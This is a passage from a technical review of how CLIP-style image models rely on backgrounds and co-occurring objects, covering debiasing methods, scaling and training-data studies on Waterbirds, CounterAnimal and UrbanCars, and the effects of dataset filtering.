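where c with subscripts l and h is the contribution of attention head h in layer l. They compared these contributions with text embeddings to identify what each head responds to, then set the contributions of selected heads to zero to reduce misleading cues.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, automated the selection of components. They described location with seven words, including "sea", "forest" and "marsh", and scored each component by how closely its response to those words followed that of the whole embedding. They then replaced the contribution of each of the ten components most closely tied to location but not to birds with its average over the Waterbirds pictures.

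Replacing a component's output with its average removes the differences in that output between pictures. Suppose a component adds 0.03 to the "waterbird" score when the picture shows water and subtracts 0.01 when it shows land. With equal numbers of each, the replacement adds 0.01 to every picture's score, so the component no longer helps tell water from land.

For a CLIP ViT-B/16, this raised worst-group accuracy from 50.7% to 74.4% and average accuracy from 72.7% to 79.0%. Balasubramanian and colleagues had rebuilt Waterbirds without background photographs that already contained birds, so birds in the backgrounds can't explain the result. The method used no bird labels. The remaining components must therefore have contained useful information about the birds, which location information had previously outweighed.

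This fits with *Debiasing CLIP* (2025), which sorted attention heads by whether they represented the bird or the background. Most heads in the bird group mainly represented species.

However, the separation is incomplete. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that one component can represent several features and that several components can share one feature. They also examined only each component's direct contribution to the embedding, so location information could still reach the embedding through later components.

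Results on UrbanCars show the risk of removing too much. Peng and colleagues tested Gandelsman and colleagues' method there with a ViT-B/16.

| Pictures | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues match the car | 82.0% | 58.0% |
| Wrong background | 37.2% | 50.8% |
| Wrong extra object | 70.0% | 52.8% |

Accuracy on the wrong background rose, but all three scores ended up close to the 50% expected from guessing. The removal seems to have destroyed information about the cars as well as the scenery.

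### Removing a background direction

Dai and Joshi instead removed the background from the final embedding. They encoded a picture of the background alone, then subtracted the part of the bird picture's embedding that pointed in the same direction. If v is the bird picture's embedding and b is the background's, both of length 1, the new embedding is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot b)\,b$$

The ordinary layer's worst-group accuracy for the vision transformer rose from 72.3% to 88.2% with the exact background from each picture, and to 82.4% with 20 random nature photographs for every picture. The same photographs barely helped the ResNet, whose accuracy rose from 61.4% to 62.8%.

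Written descriptions were less reliable than pictures. When Dai and Joshi used the embedding of a prompt such as "a photo of land", the vision transformer's zero-shot accuracy on the worst group fell from 35.7% to 17.5%. They argue that text embeddings contain unwanted context, because they found that "a photo of a camel" was more similar to camel-free pictures of deserts than to pictures of pastures.

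That finding doesn't show whether the problem is in the text embedding or the image embeddings. CLIP's training could have moved the text embedding for "camel" towards images of deserts, or the embeddings of those images towards "camel", and either would produce the same similarity score.

*SwordBench* tests many ways of finding such directions, including on CounterAnimal. Linear classifiers detected concepts as well as more complex classifiers did, which suggests that many concepts correspond roughly to directions in the embedding. But methods that detected a concept well did not always remove it cleanly. The benchmark measures "collateral damage", the change in accuracy on pictures that never contained the concept.

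In a test on celebrity portraits with DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, two methods had fairly similar detection scores of 0.88 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But removing the directions they found changed accuracy on unaffected pictures by 0.02 points for one and 15.3 points for the other.

Dividing the embedding more finely may help. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. On Waterbirds, switching off some of these features worked better than switching off the model's own units.

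### Embeddings as sums of objects and backgrounds

All these corrections would be easier if the embedding of a bird on a lake were just the sum of a bird vector and a lake vector. Zaazou and Thomas tested this on 300,000 composite pictures, each made by pasting a random object onto a random background. They measured the cosine similarity between the composite's embedding and the sum of its parts:

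$$S = \frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_{ab}\rVert\,\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}$$

Here a is the object, b is the background and ab is the composite. The average score was 0.79 to 0.82 for CLIP and 0.90 to 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with 0.64 to 0.66 for DINOv2. Zaazou and Thomas concluded that CLIP-style models represent objects and backgrounds nearly additively.

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because the embeddings of natural images all point in broadly similar directions. If any two pictures had a similarity of 0.7, a completely unrelated picture would score

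$$\frac{0.7+0.7}{\sqrt{2+2\times0.7}} \approx 0.76$$

against the sum of two others. Comparing each composite with the wrong object or the wrong background would show how much of the score reflects real additivity. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) also found an approximately additive structure, but it was clearer in text embeddings and more distorted in CLIP's image embeddings.

Additivity alone would not prevent shortcuts, because a lake vector that points partly towards "waterbird" would still raise the "waterbird" score. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues that reliable recognition of new combinations also requires the directions for different concepts to be nearly at right angles.

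Another test by Zaazou and Thomas gives more direct evidence that the embedding still holds the object. They pasted the same object onto many backgrounds and averaged the embeddings. As they added backgrounds, the average became more similar to the object's name and less similar to the names of backgrounds. The encoder was frozen, so the information about the object was already in the individual embeddings.

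They then retrained the encoder to produce these averages, so each object had the same target embedding whatever the background. On Waterbirds, this raised CLIP's zero-shot worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 72.1%, and SigLIP 2's from 50.9% to 59.1%.

CounterAnimal is a harder test because it uses real photographs, while the training used pasted birds. Zaazou and Thomas tested two pairs of similar birds, bramblings versus bulbuls and ptarmigans versus prairie chickens. For the first pair, SigLIP 2's zero-shot worst-group accuracy rose from 36.3% to 56.7%. That is a large gain, but 56.7% is still not much better than guessing between two answers.

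A further experiment by Zaazou and Thomas shows why results on pasted pictures need this kind of check. They replaced the object averages with two random vectors, one for each class. The retrained model still reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy on pasted birds, but its worst-group accuracy on real photographs fell as low as 11.7%. Retraining had taught it to ignore the backgrounds, but it had also lost much of what it had learned about birds.

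### Correcting a picture without labels

Wu and Cai's method, SegDebias, leaves CLIP unchanged and requires no labelled pictures.

1. A detector finds the bird, and a segmentation model outlines it.
2. An optimiser makes small changes to the rest of the picture until it is almost equally similar to every class prompt.
3. The method puts the original bird back, and CLIP classifies the result.

For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.3% to 71.6%, and average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.2%. For ViT-B/16, worst-group accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 36.4%, and average accuracy fell from 79.8% to 74.8%.

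With only the bird visible, ViT-L/14 reached a worst-group accuracy of 56.5%, far below what Rubinstein and colleagues got from the same backbone by masking backgrounds and using species names as prompts. Better-worded prompts might therefore recover some of the accuracy that SegDebias does not.

*Think Twice* describes a similar approach that uses CLIP itself to locate the object, which avoids the need for a separate detector.

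### What each method needs in advance

These methods all need some information that an ordinary zero-shot user might not have.

| Method | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Contrastive adapter | Class labels for training, and group labels for choosing settings |
| Balanced last layer | Class and background labels, with examples from every group |
| Replacing location components | Words for locations, the class to protect, and a set of unlabelled pictures |
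| Removing a background direction | Pictures of similar backgrounds |
| Zaazou and Thomas's retraining | Cut-out objects of the same broad kind, and varied backgrounds |
| Density-aware translation | Names of the backgrounds, and a small reference set with equal numbers from each group |
| SegDebias | The part of the picture to classify, plus a detector and a segmentation model |
| Peng and colleagues' subtraction | Class names and a pool of other scenes |

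Density-aware translation lowers a picture's score for a group when its embedding is unlike those of the group's reference pictures. A variant uses CLIP to guess the backgrounds of the reference pictures, but someone still has to list the possible backgrounds.

Some of these requirements are easy to meet. Zaazou and Thomas's retraining worked almost as well with 50 cut-out birds as with about 5,000, though it made the encoder worse at recognising backgrounds. Other requirements can't be met in the cases where help is most needed. When every training bird is on its usual background, a balanced layer has no rare examples to learn from, and an ordinary layer on SigLIP 2's embeddings scored only 21.9% on the worst group.

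Most corrections also target a cue that someone has already identified. For example, removing components tied to location would not stop CLIP from using a baby to recognise a pacifier. SegDebias doesn't need a list of misleading cues, but the relevant part of the picture has to be specified.

The unmodified model still makes the original mistakes. An adapter can correctly classify 83.7% of the worst group from the embeddings of OpenAI's ResNet-50, but the model itself gets 36.6% when used zero-shot with the same prompts.

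It is also unclear how far the results for birds apply to other objects. Peng and colleagues' subtraction helped much less on UrbanCars than on Waterbirds. The embedding may have lost the differences between the cars, or the correction may have failed to recover them. Training a balanced last layer on the same embeddings would help distinguish these explanations.

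## Comparing released models by size and amount of data

Two studies of released models seem to conflict on whether larger models or more training data reduce shortcuts, but much of the conflict disappears after accounting for general accuracy and the differences between the two tests. On CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues found that larger models had smaller easy–hard gaps and that larger training sets helped little. Sarridis and colleagues audited 194 models and found that a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values in its network) did not predict its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, while the amount of training data did.

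### Size and data on CounterAnimal

The table gives CounterAnimal results for models of five sizes trained on LAION-2B, and for ViT-L/14 trained on other data. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides each model's error rate on the hard photographs by its error rate on the easy ones.

| Training data | Backbone | Easy | Hard | Gap | Hard error ÷ easy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | ViT-B/16 | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 | 1.75 |
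| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 | 1.90 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-H/14 | 85.74% | 73.13% | 12.61 | 1.88 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-g/14 | 86.81% | 73.32% | 13.49 | 2.02 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 | 1.85 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L/14 | 80.90% | 63.31% | 17.59 | 1.92 |
| OpenAI | ViT-L/14 | 85.38% | 70.28% | 15.10 | 2.03 |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-L/14 | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 | 1.88 |

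Among models trained on LAION-2B, the gap almost halved from the smallest model to the largest. The amount of data made less difference. LAION-2B has about five times as many pairs as LAION-400M, but training on it reduced the gap by only 1.63 points for ViT-L/14 and 0.94 points for ViT-B/16. Even those reductions may be partly artificial, because the reference model used to determine the groups was trained on LAION-400M. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset can contain the same biases as a smaller one, which agrees with the linear models of contrastive training.

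Individual animals also varied a lot around these averages. Of the two LAION-400M models, ViT-L/14 had a larger gap than ViT-B/16 for 19 of the 45 animals. For polar bears, the gap fell from 20.1 points to 9.1. For garter snakes, it rose from 39.5 to 67.4, because the larger model was much better at recognising them on grass (85.9%, up from 61.5%) and slightly worse on earth (18.5%, down from 22.1%).

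### Fewer mistakes on both groups

Larger model size looks less helpful when measured by error ratios than by gaps. ViT-bigG/14 made fewer than half as many mistakes as ViT-B/16 on both the easy and the hard photographs, but both models were still a little under twice as likely to be wrong on the hard background as on the easy one.

A gap in percentage points shrinks automatically as a model's error rate falls. Suppose the hard background always multiplies a model's error rate by 1.85. A model that gets 27% of the easy photographs wrong then has a gap of 23 points, and a model that gets 12% wrong has a gap of 10, even though the background raises both error rates by the same proportion.

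The gap is the useful measure for someone who wants to count animals on grass, because the larger model makes about 11 extra mistakes per 100 photographs instead of 20. But the smaller gap is poor evidence that larger models have learned to depend less on the background.

The accuracy gap and the error ratio are also misleading for very weak models. A ViT-B/32 trained on a 14-million-pair subset of DataComp scored 25.91% on the easy photographs and 11.65% on the hard ones. Its gap of 14.26 points is smaller than that of OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but only because it had so little accuracy to lose. Its error ratio is only 1.19 because a model that is already wrong on about three quarters of the easy photographs can't be wrong twice as often on the hard ones.

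Effective robustness, the distance above Taori and colleagues' trend line, is an attempt to deal with this. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, give the usual form of the line:

$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}\big(w\,\text{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here x is ordinary accuracy, and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. The logit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% is a larger change than going from 50% to 55%.

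Wang and colleagues plotted effective robustness and concluded that larger models and better data still helped more than larger datasets did. We can roughly check this using their published accuracies. If we use the easy group as the ordinary test and fit the line to all their CLIP-style models except the reference model, w is about 1.09 and b is about −0.97. For the LAION-2B models, this line gives the following predictions.

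| Backbone | Predicted accuracy on hard group | Actual accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 53.0% | 53.2% | +0.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | 66.8% | 66.3% | −0.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 76.0% | 77.0% | +0.9 |

By this calculation, almost all of the improvement on hard backgrounds is what we would expect from better overall accuracy. The largest model may have a small additional advantage. Fitting the line to other models, or on another scale, could change this result somewhat.

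Larger models show no sign of an advantage on CounterAnimal-I, the version whose groups came from an ImageNet model's mistakes. Among LAION-2B models, the gap fell from 16.5 points for ViT-B/16 to 12.4 for ViT-bigG/14, but the error ratio rose from 1.53 to 1.91.

Tests with edited and generated pictures also show little benefit from larger models. On COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues found about as many background-driven errors in larger models as in smaller ones. On GenPairs, the penalty for unlikely pairs was only slightly smaller in the largest model.

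### Comparing models with different training data

Effective robustness is harder to interpret when the models were trained on different datasets. Shi and colleagues showed this with two groups of models, one trained on ImageNet and the other on 15 million captioned photographs from YFCC, a collection of Flickr pictures. The shifted test was ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of ImageNet's classes.

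The YFCC models seemed more robust when the ordinary test was ImageNet, and the ImageNet models seemed more robust when it was held-out YFCC pictures. Each group had lower ordinary accuracy when tested on the other group's data, which lowered the accuracy predicted from it and made the group look better by comparison.

They proposed using both ordinary tests together:

$$\beta(x,y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

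With this correction, the apparent advantage of CLIP-style models shrank considerably. On CounterAnimal, the problem affects comparisons between CLIP-style and ImageNet models and, to some extent, between LAION and DataComp models. Comparing model sizes within the LAION-2B series avoids it because all the models had the same training data.

A controlled study of scaling found a similar pattern on other shifted tests. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), the error rate E falls as a power of the computation C used in training:

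$$E = \beta C^{\alpha}$$

In this formula, β is a constant. For models trained on LAION data, α was −0.11 on ImageNet and −0.13 on its shifted versions. Ten times as much computation would therefore reduce errors by about 22% on ImageNet and 26% on the shifted versions, leaving the ratio between the two error rates almost unchanged.

OpenAI's models improved faster on the shifted tests, with exponents of −0.16 and −0.24, but these estimates come from only three models. The tests also include drawings and other changes of style, so they measure much more than the effect of backgrounds.

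### The audit of 194 models

Sarridis and colleagues ran zero-shot tests on nearly every model in the OpenCLIP collection, from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models belong to 16 families and were trained on 24 datasets, which range from 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs.

Besides UrbanCars, the audit used ImageNet to measure general ability and CelebA's portraits to measure a simpler bias, in which a person's gender leads models to misclassify their hair colour. The CelebA test does not involve backgrounds or co-occurring objects.

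The table gives rank correlations between properties of the models and their scores. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists are in the same order, −1 when they are in opposite orders, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated.

| Property | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
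| Number of image patches | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Patch size | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Input width | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

On UrbanCars, the correlation between worst-group accuracy and parameter count is close to zero, and the correlation with ImageNet accuracy is only 0.27. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

The near-zero result for model size partly depends on the prompts. When the researchers repeated the test with 80 templates, the correlation with parameter count rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and that with data size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. With 194 independent models, a correlation as strong as 0.19 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It is therefore too strong to say that model size has no relationship with the result, although it still mattered less than data size.

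### When only the backbone's size changes

Correlations across models this varied can mislead, because large models also tend to be newer. The researchers therefore found 11 series in which the models share a family, training data, input width and patch size but differ in backbone size. The table lists worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars for each series. CLIPA is a family with a cheaper training method, and "gopt" is the largest SigLIP 2 size.

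| Family and training data | Input width | Sizes | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, LAION-2B | 224 | L, H, g, bigG | 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0%, 78.4% |
| CLIP, CommonCrawl-2.5B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 48.0%, 26.8%, 55.6% |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 224 | L, H, bigG | 52.8%, 79.2%, 58.4% |
| CLIPA, DataComp-1B | 336 | L, H, bigG | 58.4%, 78.4%, 58.4% |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 224 | H, bigG | 46.1%, 52.0% |
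| CLIP, MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 378 | H, bigG | 76.8%, 31.2% |
| SigLIP, WebLI | 256 | B, L | 61.6%, 36.8% |
| SigLIP, WebLI | 384 | B, L | 67.2%, 56.8% |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 256 | B, L, gopt | 82.4%, 34.4%, 50.4% |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 384 | B, L, gopt | 78.4%, 38.4%, 73.6% |
| SigLIP 2, WebLI | 512 | B, L | 77.6%, 52.0% |

Across 26 comparisons, larger models were 4.2 points worse on average, with 12 rises, 13 falls and one tie. On ImageNet, the larger model was better in 25 of the 26.

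The 26 comparisons include every pair within a series, so the four LAION-2B models supply six. Comparing only the smallest and largest model in each series is simpler. In all five SigLIP and SigLIP 2 series, the largest model scored lower than the smallest. In the other six series, the largest model scored about 6 to 8 points higher in four, the same in one and 45.6 points lower in one. Much of the average decline therefore comes from a few related Google models, and much of the rest comes from one MetaCLIP 2 model.

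Chance can't explain swings as large as the fall from 82.4% to 34.4%. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the UrbanCars test set has 1,000 pictures, which would put 125 in each of the eight groups if they are equal in size. A score of 50% on 125 pictures has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so small differences between models are unreliable. For example, two versions of SigLIP whose input widths differ by only six pixels scored 86.4% and 81.6%.

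One possible cause is a shift in the model's overall tendency to answer "urban" or "country" car, which can lower worst-group accuracy on its own. Small differences in the embeddings for "truck" or "sedan" could change many answers at once. Comparing all eight group scores for each model would show whether the errors depend on the car's class or its surroundings.

### One misleading cue or two

CounterAnimal changes only the background, while the worst UrbanCars groups usually combine a misleading background with a misleading object. Sarridis and colleagues also calculated correlations for different kinds of UrbanCars pictures, which makes the two studies easier to compare.

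| Which cues mislead | Correlation with model size | Correlation with data size |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background only | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Extra object only | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

When only the background was misleading, larger models did tend to be more accurate, as on CounterAnimal. The correlation between size and accuracy was almost as strong as when both cues were helpful. This again looks like general improvement, although correlations don't show how much accuracy changed in each case.

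The conflict is therefore mostly about misleading objects. The researchers suggest that larger models make better use of context, which helps when the context matches the car but becomes unreliable when several cues conflict with it. That explanation doesn't fit the background row very well, since a model that made more use of scenery should do worse when the scenery is wrong. Small models may fail to recognise a fire hydrant or a cow at the side of the picture, while larger ones recognise it and are influenced by it, but the audit did not test this.

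Two misleading cues can also reduce accuracy far more together than separately. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 with standard training on UrbanCars lost 8.3 points of accuracy when the background was misleading, 10.1 when the co-occurring object was, and 61.4 when both were. This classifier learned the cues from the dataset's biased training images, so the figures don't apply to zero-shot models. They do show that a model can do fairly well when only one cue is misleading and still fail badly on the worst group.

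### How much data is enough

The two studies' findings on data are more similar than their main results suggest. In the audit, the average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 60.3% for models trained on LAION-400M and 62.2% for those trained on LAION-2B. For ViT-B/16, the difference was less than one percentage point. Only ViT-B/32 improved much, from 52.0% to 66.0%.

Most of the correlation with data size may come from models trained on much smaller datasets. For models trained on CommonPool, average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 21.2% with 13 million pairs, 40.7% with 128 million, 62.0% with a billion and 60.8% with 12.8 billion. The models trained on the smallest pool could hardly recognise anything, with only 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Between the two largest pools, ImageNet accuracy rose from 54.0% to 74.7%, while UrbanCars accuracy stayed about the same.

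Wang and colleagues mainly compared datasets with at least 400 million pairs, where the audit's gains had already levelled off. One smaller dataset in their extra results suggests the same pattern. A ViT-B/16 trained on a 140-million-pair subset of DataComp had a gap of 21.66 points, compared with 16.12 for the full dataset.

A model trains on each pair in its dataset repeatedly, so it processes more examples than the dataset has pairs. After 13 billion examples, a model trained on 400 million pairs has processed each one about 32 times, and a model trained on LAION-2B about six times. Cherti and colleagues varied the number of pairs and the number of examples separately. For ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, going from 400 million to two billion pairs either did not improve accuracy or lowered it, until they increased training to 34 billion examples.

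The reverse was true for ViT-L/14, where longer training barely helped on LAION-400M but helped more on a larger dataset. They also trained a ViT-B/32 on a random 400 million pairs from LAION-2B to check whether the two LAION collections differ in more than size. It performed about as well as one trained on LAION-400M.

The same distinction complicates the DataComp comparison above. According to their names, the released model trained on the 140-million-pair subset processed about a billion examples, and the one trained on the full set processed about 13 billion. The smaller gap could come from more varied data or from longer training.

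### Patch size and resolution

Smaller patches and wider inputs both give the image encoder more patches to work with:

$$\text{number of patches} = \left(\frac{\text{input width}}{\text{patch size}}\right)^2$$

A 224×224-pixel image contains 49 patches of 32×32 pixels or 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. More patches should help a model capture the details of a small object.

In the audit's seven matched comparisons, going from 16-pixel to 32-pixel patches lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points on average. Three models lost 14 to 22 points, and another three lost less than 2, which is well within the noise. The DataComp model gained 9.2 points. It also gained 4.5 points on ImageNet, where all the others lost accuracy, so the two DataComp models probably differed in more than patch size.

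CounterAnimal gives some evidence that smaller patches help. Besides the reference model, it tested four models with 32-pixel patches, and all four scored 2 to 4 points below the trend line described earlier. But the reference model also had 32-pixel patches, so the photographs that were hard for it may be especially hard for similar models.

Higher resolution raised UrbanCars scores by an average of 3.4 points over 25 comparisons, but not reliably. For MetaCLIP 2, increasing the input resolution from 224 to 378 pixels raised worst-group accuracy from 46.1% to 76.8% for ViT-H/14 but lowered it from 52.0% to 31.2% for ViT-bigG/14.

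The same pair of models can rank in opposite order on the two tests. For ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, the higher-resolution version did better than the lower-resolution one on CounterAnimal (a gap of 6.56 points compared with 9.42) but worse on UrbanCars (a worst-group accuracy of 78.4% compared with 84.8%).

### Telling true pictures from look-alikes

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, tested the opposite mistake, in which a model gives a high score to a picture that has the misleading cue but not the object. They found such cases by looking inside CLIP.

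1. They trained a sparse autoencoder to describe each picture's representation in the last layer with 64 active components out of a possible 30,000.
2. For each ImageNet class, they estimated how much each component usually contributes to the similarity between a picture of that class and its name.
3. They looked for pictures of other things that still scored highly for the class. If a component contributed more than three standard deviations above its usual amount, they marked it as suspicious.
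4. They inspected the marked components by hand and collected pictures in which those components were strongly active.

They estimated each component's contribution by multiplying its activity by the rate at which the similarity changes with that activity. Switching off the components with the highest estimates lowered CLIP's scores faster than switching off those ranked highest by most other methods.

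The final test had 57 cases of misleading visual cues, 50 of them from an earlier study of ImageNet, and 175 cases with other causes, such as words with two meanings. For each case, the researchers calculated the "spurious AUC", the probability that a randomly chosen true picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen look-alike. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Larger models consistently did better on this measure. A general preference for one class name can't explain the result, because it would raise the scores of true pictures and look-alikes equally. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars doesn't rule out that explanation. Changing the prompts barely affected scores on the cases with misleading visual cues, whereas on Waterbirds it changed the scores a great deal.

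However, the larger models were also better at separating true pictures from unrelated ones, so general ability may again explain much of the improvement. The largest model, ViT-H/14, was trained on DFN-5B, while ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 were trained on DataComp. The researchers used ViT-B/16 to find the new cases, which could put that model at a disadvantage.

### What changes along with size

Comparisons of released models can suggest causes but can't establish them, because developers usually change several things at once. A newer model may have a larger backbone, more data, better filtering, higher resolution and a different training method. Matched comparisons help, but most have only one training run per model, so they can't show how much scores vary between runs of the same model.

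The 194 models in the audit are also far from independent. They share 24 datasets, so a bias in one dataset can affect dozens of models. If each dataset counted only once, a correlation of 0.41 with data size would barely pass the usual test of statistical significance.

Even "model size" combines the sizes of the image encoder and the text encoder. Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, trained 30 combinations of the two encoders on each of two datasets. Among the models trained on the larger dataset, total parameter count explained only about 31% of the variation in average zero-shot performance, while a formula with separate terms for the two encoders and their interaction explained about 69%.

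For most image encoders, performance peaked with a moderately sized text encoder and declined with larger ones. One model matched the standard ViT-B/16 with 55% fewer parameters. The oversized text encoders overfit, learning peculiarities of the training captions that did not carry over to new tasks. Char and colleagues didn't test backgrounds, and they used at most 12 million image-caption pairs. Overfitting may matter less with billions. Still, the audit includes multilingual models with large text encoders, and it isn't obvious how those extra parameters would help a model detect a car in an image.

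A better test would vary one factor at a time. Cherti and colleagues have already trained many of the necessary models, with several backbones, three amounts of LAION data and three lengths of training. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) used OpenCLIP models to study how model size and data size affect counting, negation and reasoning about space and time, and found that neither was enough to produce those skills. The same approach could work for shortcuts, using CounterAnimal and the scores for each of the eight UrbanCars groups.

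## What filtering and curating the training data changes

Filtering web data makes CLIP-style models more accurate, but the main filtered datasets were designed to have captions that fit the pictures and a useful range of topics, not to separate objects from their usual backgrounds. Sarridis and colleagues credit curation with raising worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by up to 25 points. Most of that difference has other likely explanations, and the dataset they treat as uncurated was probably curated too.

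### How the training data became the main suspect

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in many ways, so it was hard to tell why it was more robust to distribution shift. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five explanations: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

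"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tests whether captions make models more robust, using the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photographs. It compares a network trained on these captions with CLIP's loss to one trained on the same photographs with the usual labels. Both fell on roughly the same trend line between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift, so the captions added no effective robustness. Replacing the captions with templates such as "A photo of a" plus the label raised ImageNet accuracy from 31.5% to 50.5% but didn't make the model more robust.

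They then trained a network on 15 million Flickr pictures without text, by having it match altered copies of the same picture. To turn it into a classifier, they fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. CLIP, trained on the same pictures with full captions, scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

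Changing the prompts or the contrastive loss also made little difference, and earlier work had shown that a random subset of a training set gives about the same effective robustness as the whole set. The remaining explanation was the kind of pictures in the training set. Because this explanation was reached by elimination, it doesn't identify which property of the pictures matters. The shifted tests also included sketches and artwork, not only objects in unusual settings. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question.

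The result may also be weak evidence about better captions. One of the Flickr photographs, of a payphone, is titled "A Phone Call at Night", which hardly describes how that payphone differs from others. In Xue and colleagues' theory, captions help mainly when they describe such differences.

### Which pairs the filters keep

LAION-2B keeps a picture and its caption if the caption is in English and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 gives the pair a similarity above 0.28. If a grass background lowers a picture's similarity to "polar bear", this filter will drop more pictures of polar bears on grass, which could weaken the shortcut in the next model if they were kept.

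Suppose that 90% of polar bear photos on the web show the bear on snow, and that the captions don't mention the setting. Suppose also that the image-caption similarities average 0.30 for photos on snow and 0.28 for photos on grass, with a standard deviation of 0.03 for both.

| Similarity required | Snow pictures kept | Grass pictures kept | Grass as a share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10% |
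| Above 0.28 | 75% | 50% | 7% |
| Above 0.30 | 50% | 25% | 5% |

These numbers are invented. A caption such as "polar bear on the grass at the zoo" would offset some of the loss, but there is no obvious reason a stricter filter of this kind would make the rare pairing more common.

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) builds DataComp-1B by applying two tests to a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. A pair must be in the top 30% by similarity, this time measured with OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and its image must resemble something in ImageNet. To check for resemblance, Gadre and colleagues grouped the images into 100,000 clusters and kept each cluster that was the nearest one to at least one ImageNet training image. A polar bear on grass would probably pass this second test, since ImageNet also has brown bears. A scene with no counterpart in ImageNet could fail it, so the filter tends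 to reproduce ImageNet's range of settings.

To build DFN-2B, Fang, Jose and colleagues (*Data Filtering Networks*, 2023) trained a new CLIP ViT-B/32 to score image-caption pairs. They trained it on 357 million human-verified pairs, then on smaller collections that included ImageNet, and kept the top 15% of the same 12.8-billion-pair pool. The filter scores each pair separately, so a polar bear on grass scores no higher when the pool already has thousands on snow. It's hard to predict how much the filter's own shortcuts affect the dataset, because good classifiers are not necessarily good filters. One model with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP filtered data about as well.

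MetaCLIP selects image-caption pairs by searching the captions for keywords, then balances the topics. Two pictures captioned "polar bear" are therefore equally likely to be selected, whatever is behind the bear. Balancing can change the number of polar bears relative to dogs, but if nine in ten polar bears were on snow before, about nine in ten still will be.

Filtering still raises general accuracy. The next table combines results for ViT-L/14 models from Gadre and colleagues and from Fang, Jose and colleagues. All four training sets came from the same pool, and every model processed 12.8 billion examples.

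| Filter | ImageNet | Average of six shifted tests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 61.2% | 11.1 points |
| LAION-2B's rule | 75.5% | 63.7% | 11.8 points |
| DataComp-1B | 79.2% | 67.9% | 11.3 points |
| DFN-2B | 81.4% | 68.8% | 12.6 points |

The filters improved accuracy on both unshifted and shifted tests but didn't narrow the accuracy gap between them. The shifted tests cover much more than backgrounds, but the evidence specific to backgrounds is similar. On CounterAnimal, DataComp and DFN models had smaller gaps than LAION models but broadly similar error ratios. On COVAR, the background's share of errors varied little between ViT-L/14 models with different training data.

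### What DFNDR-2B adds to the same pairs

DFNDR-2B, the dataset with the highest average on UrbanCars, selects no new pictures. In *MobileCLIP2*, Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025) started with the pairs in DFN-2B, so a polar bear on grass is either in both datasets or in neither. They added two things to each pair:

- five captions written by an image-captioning model
- embeddings of the picture and its captions from two larger CLIP models, called teachers

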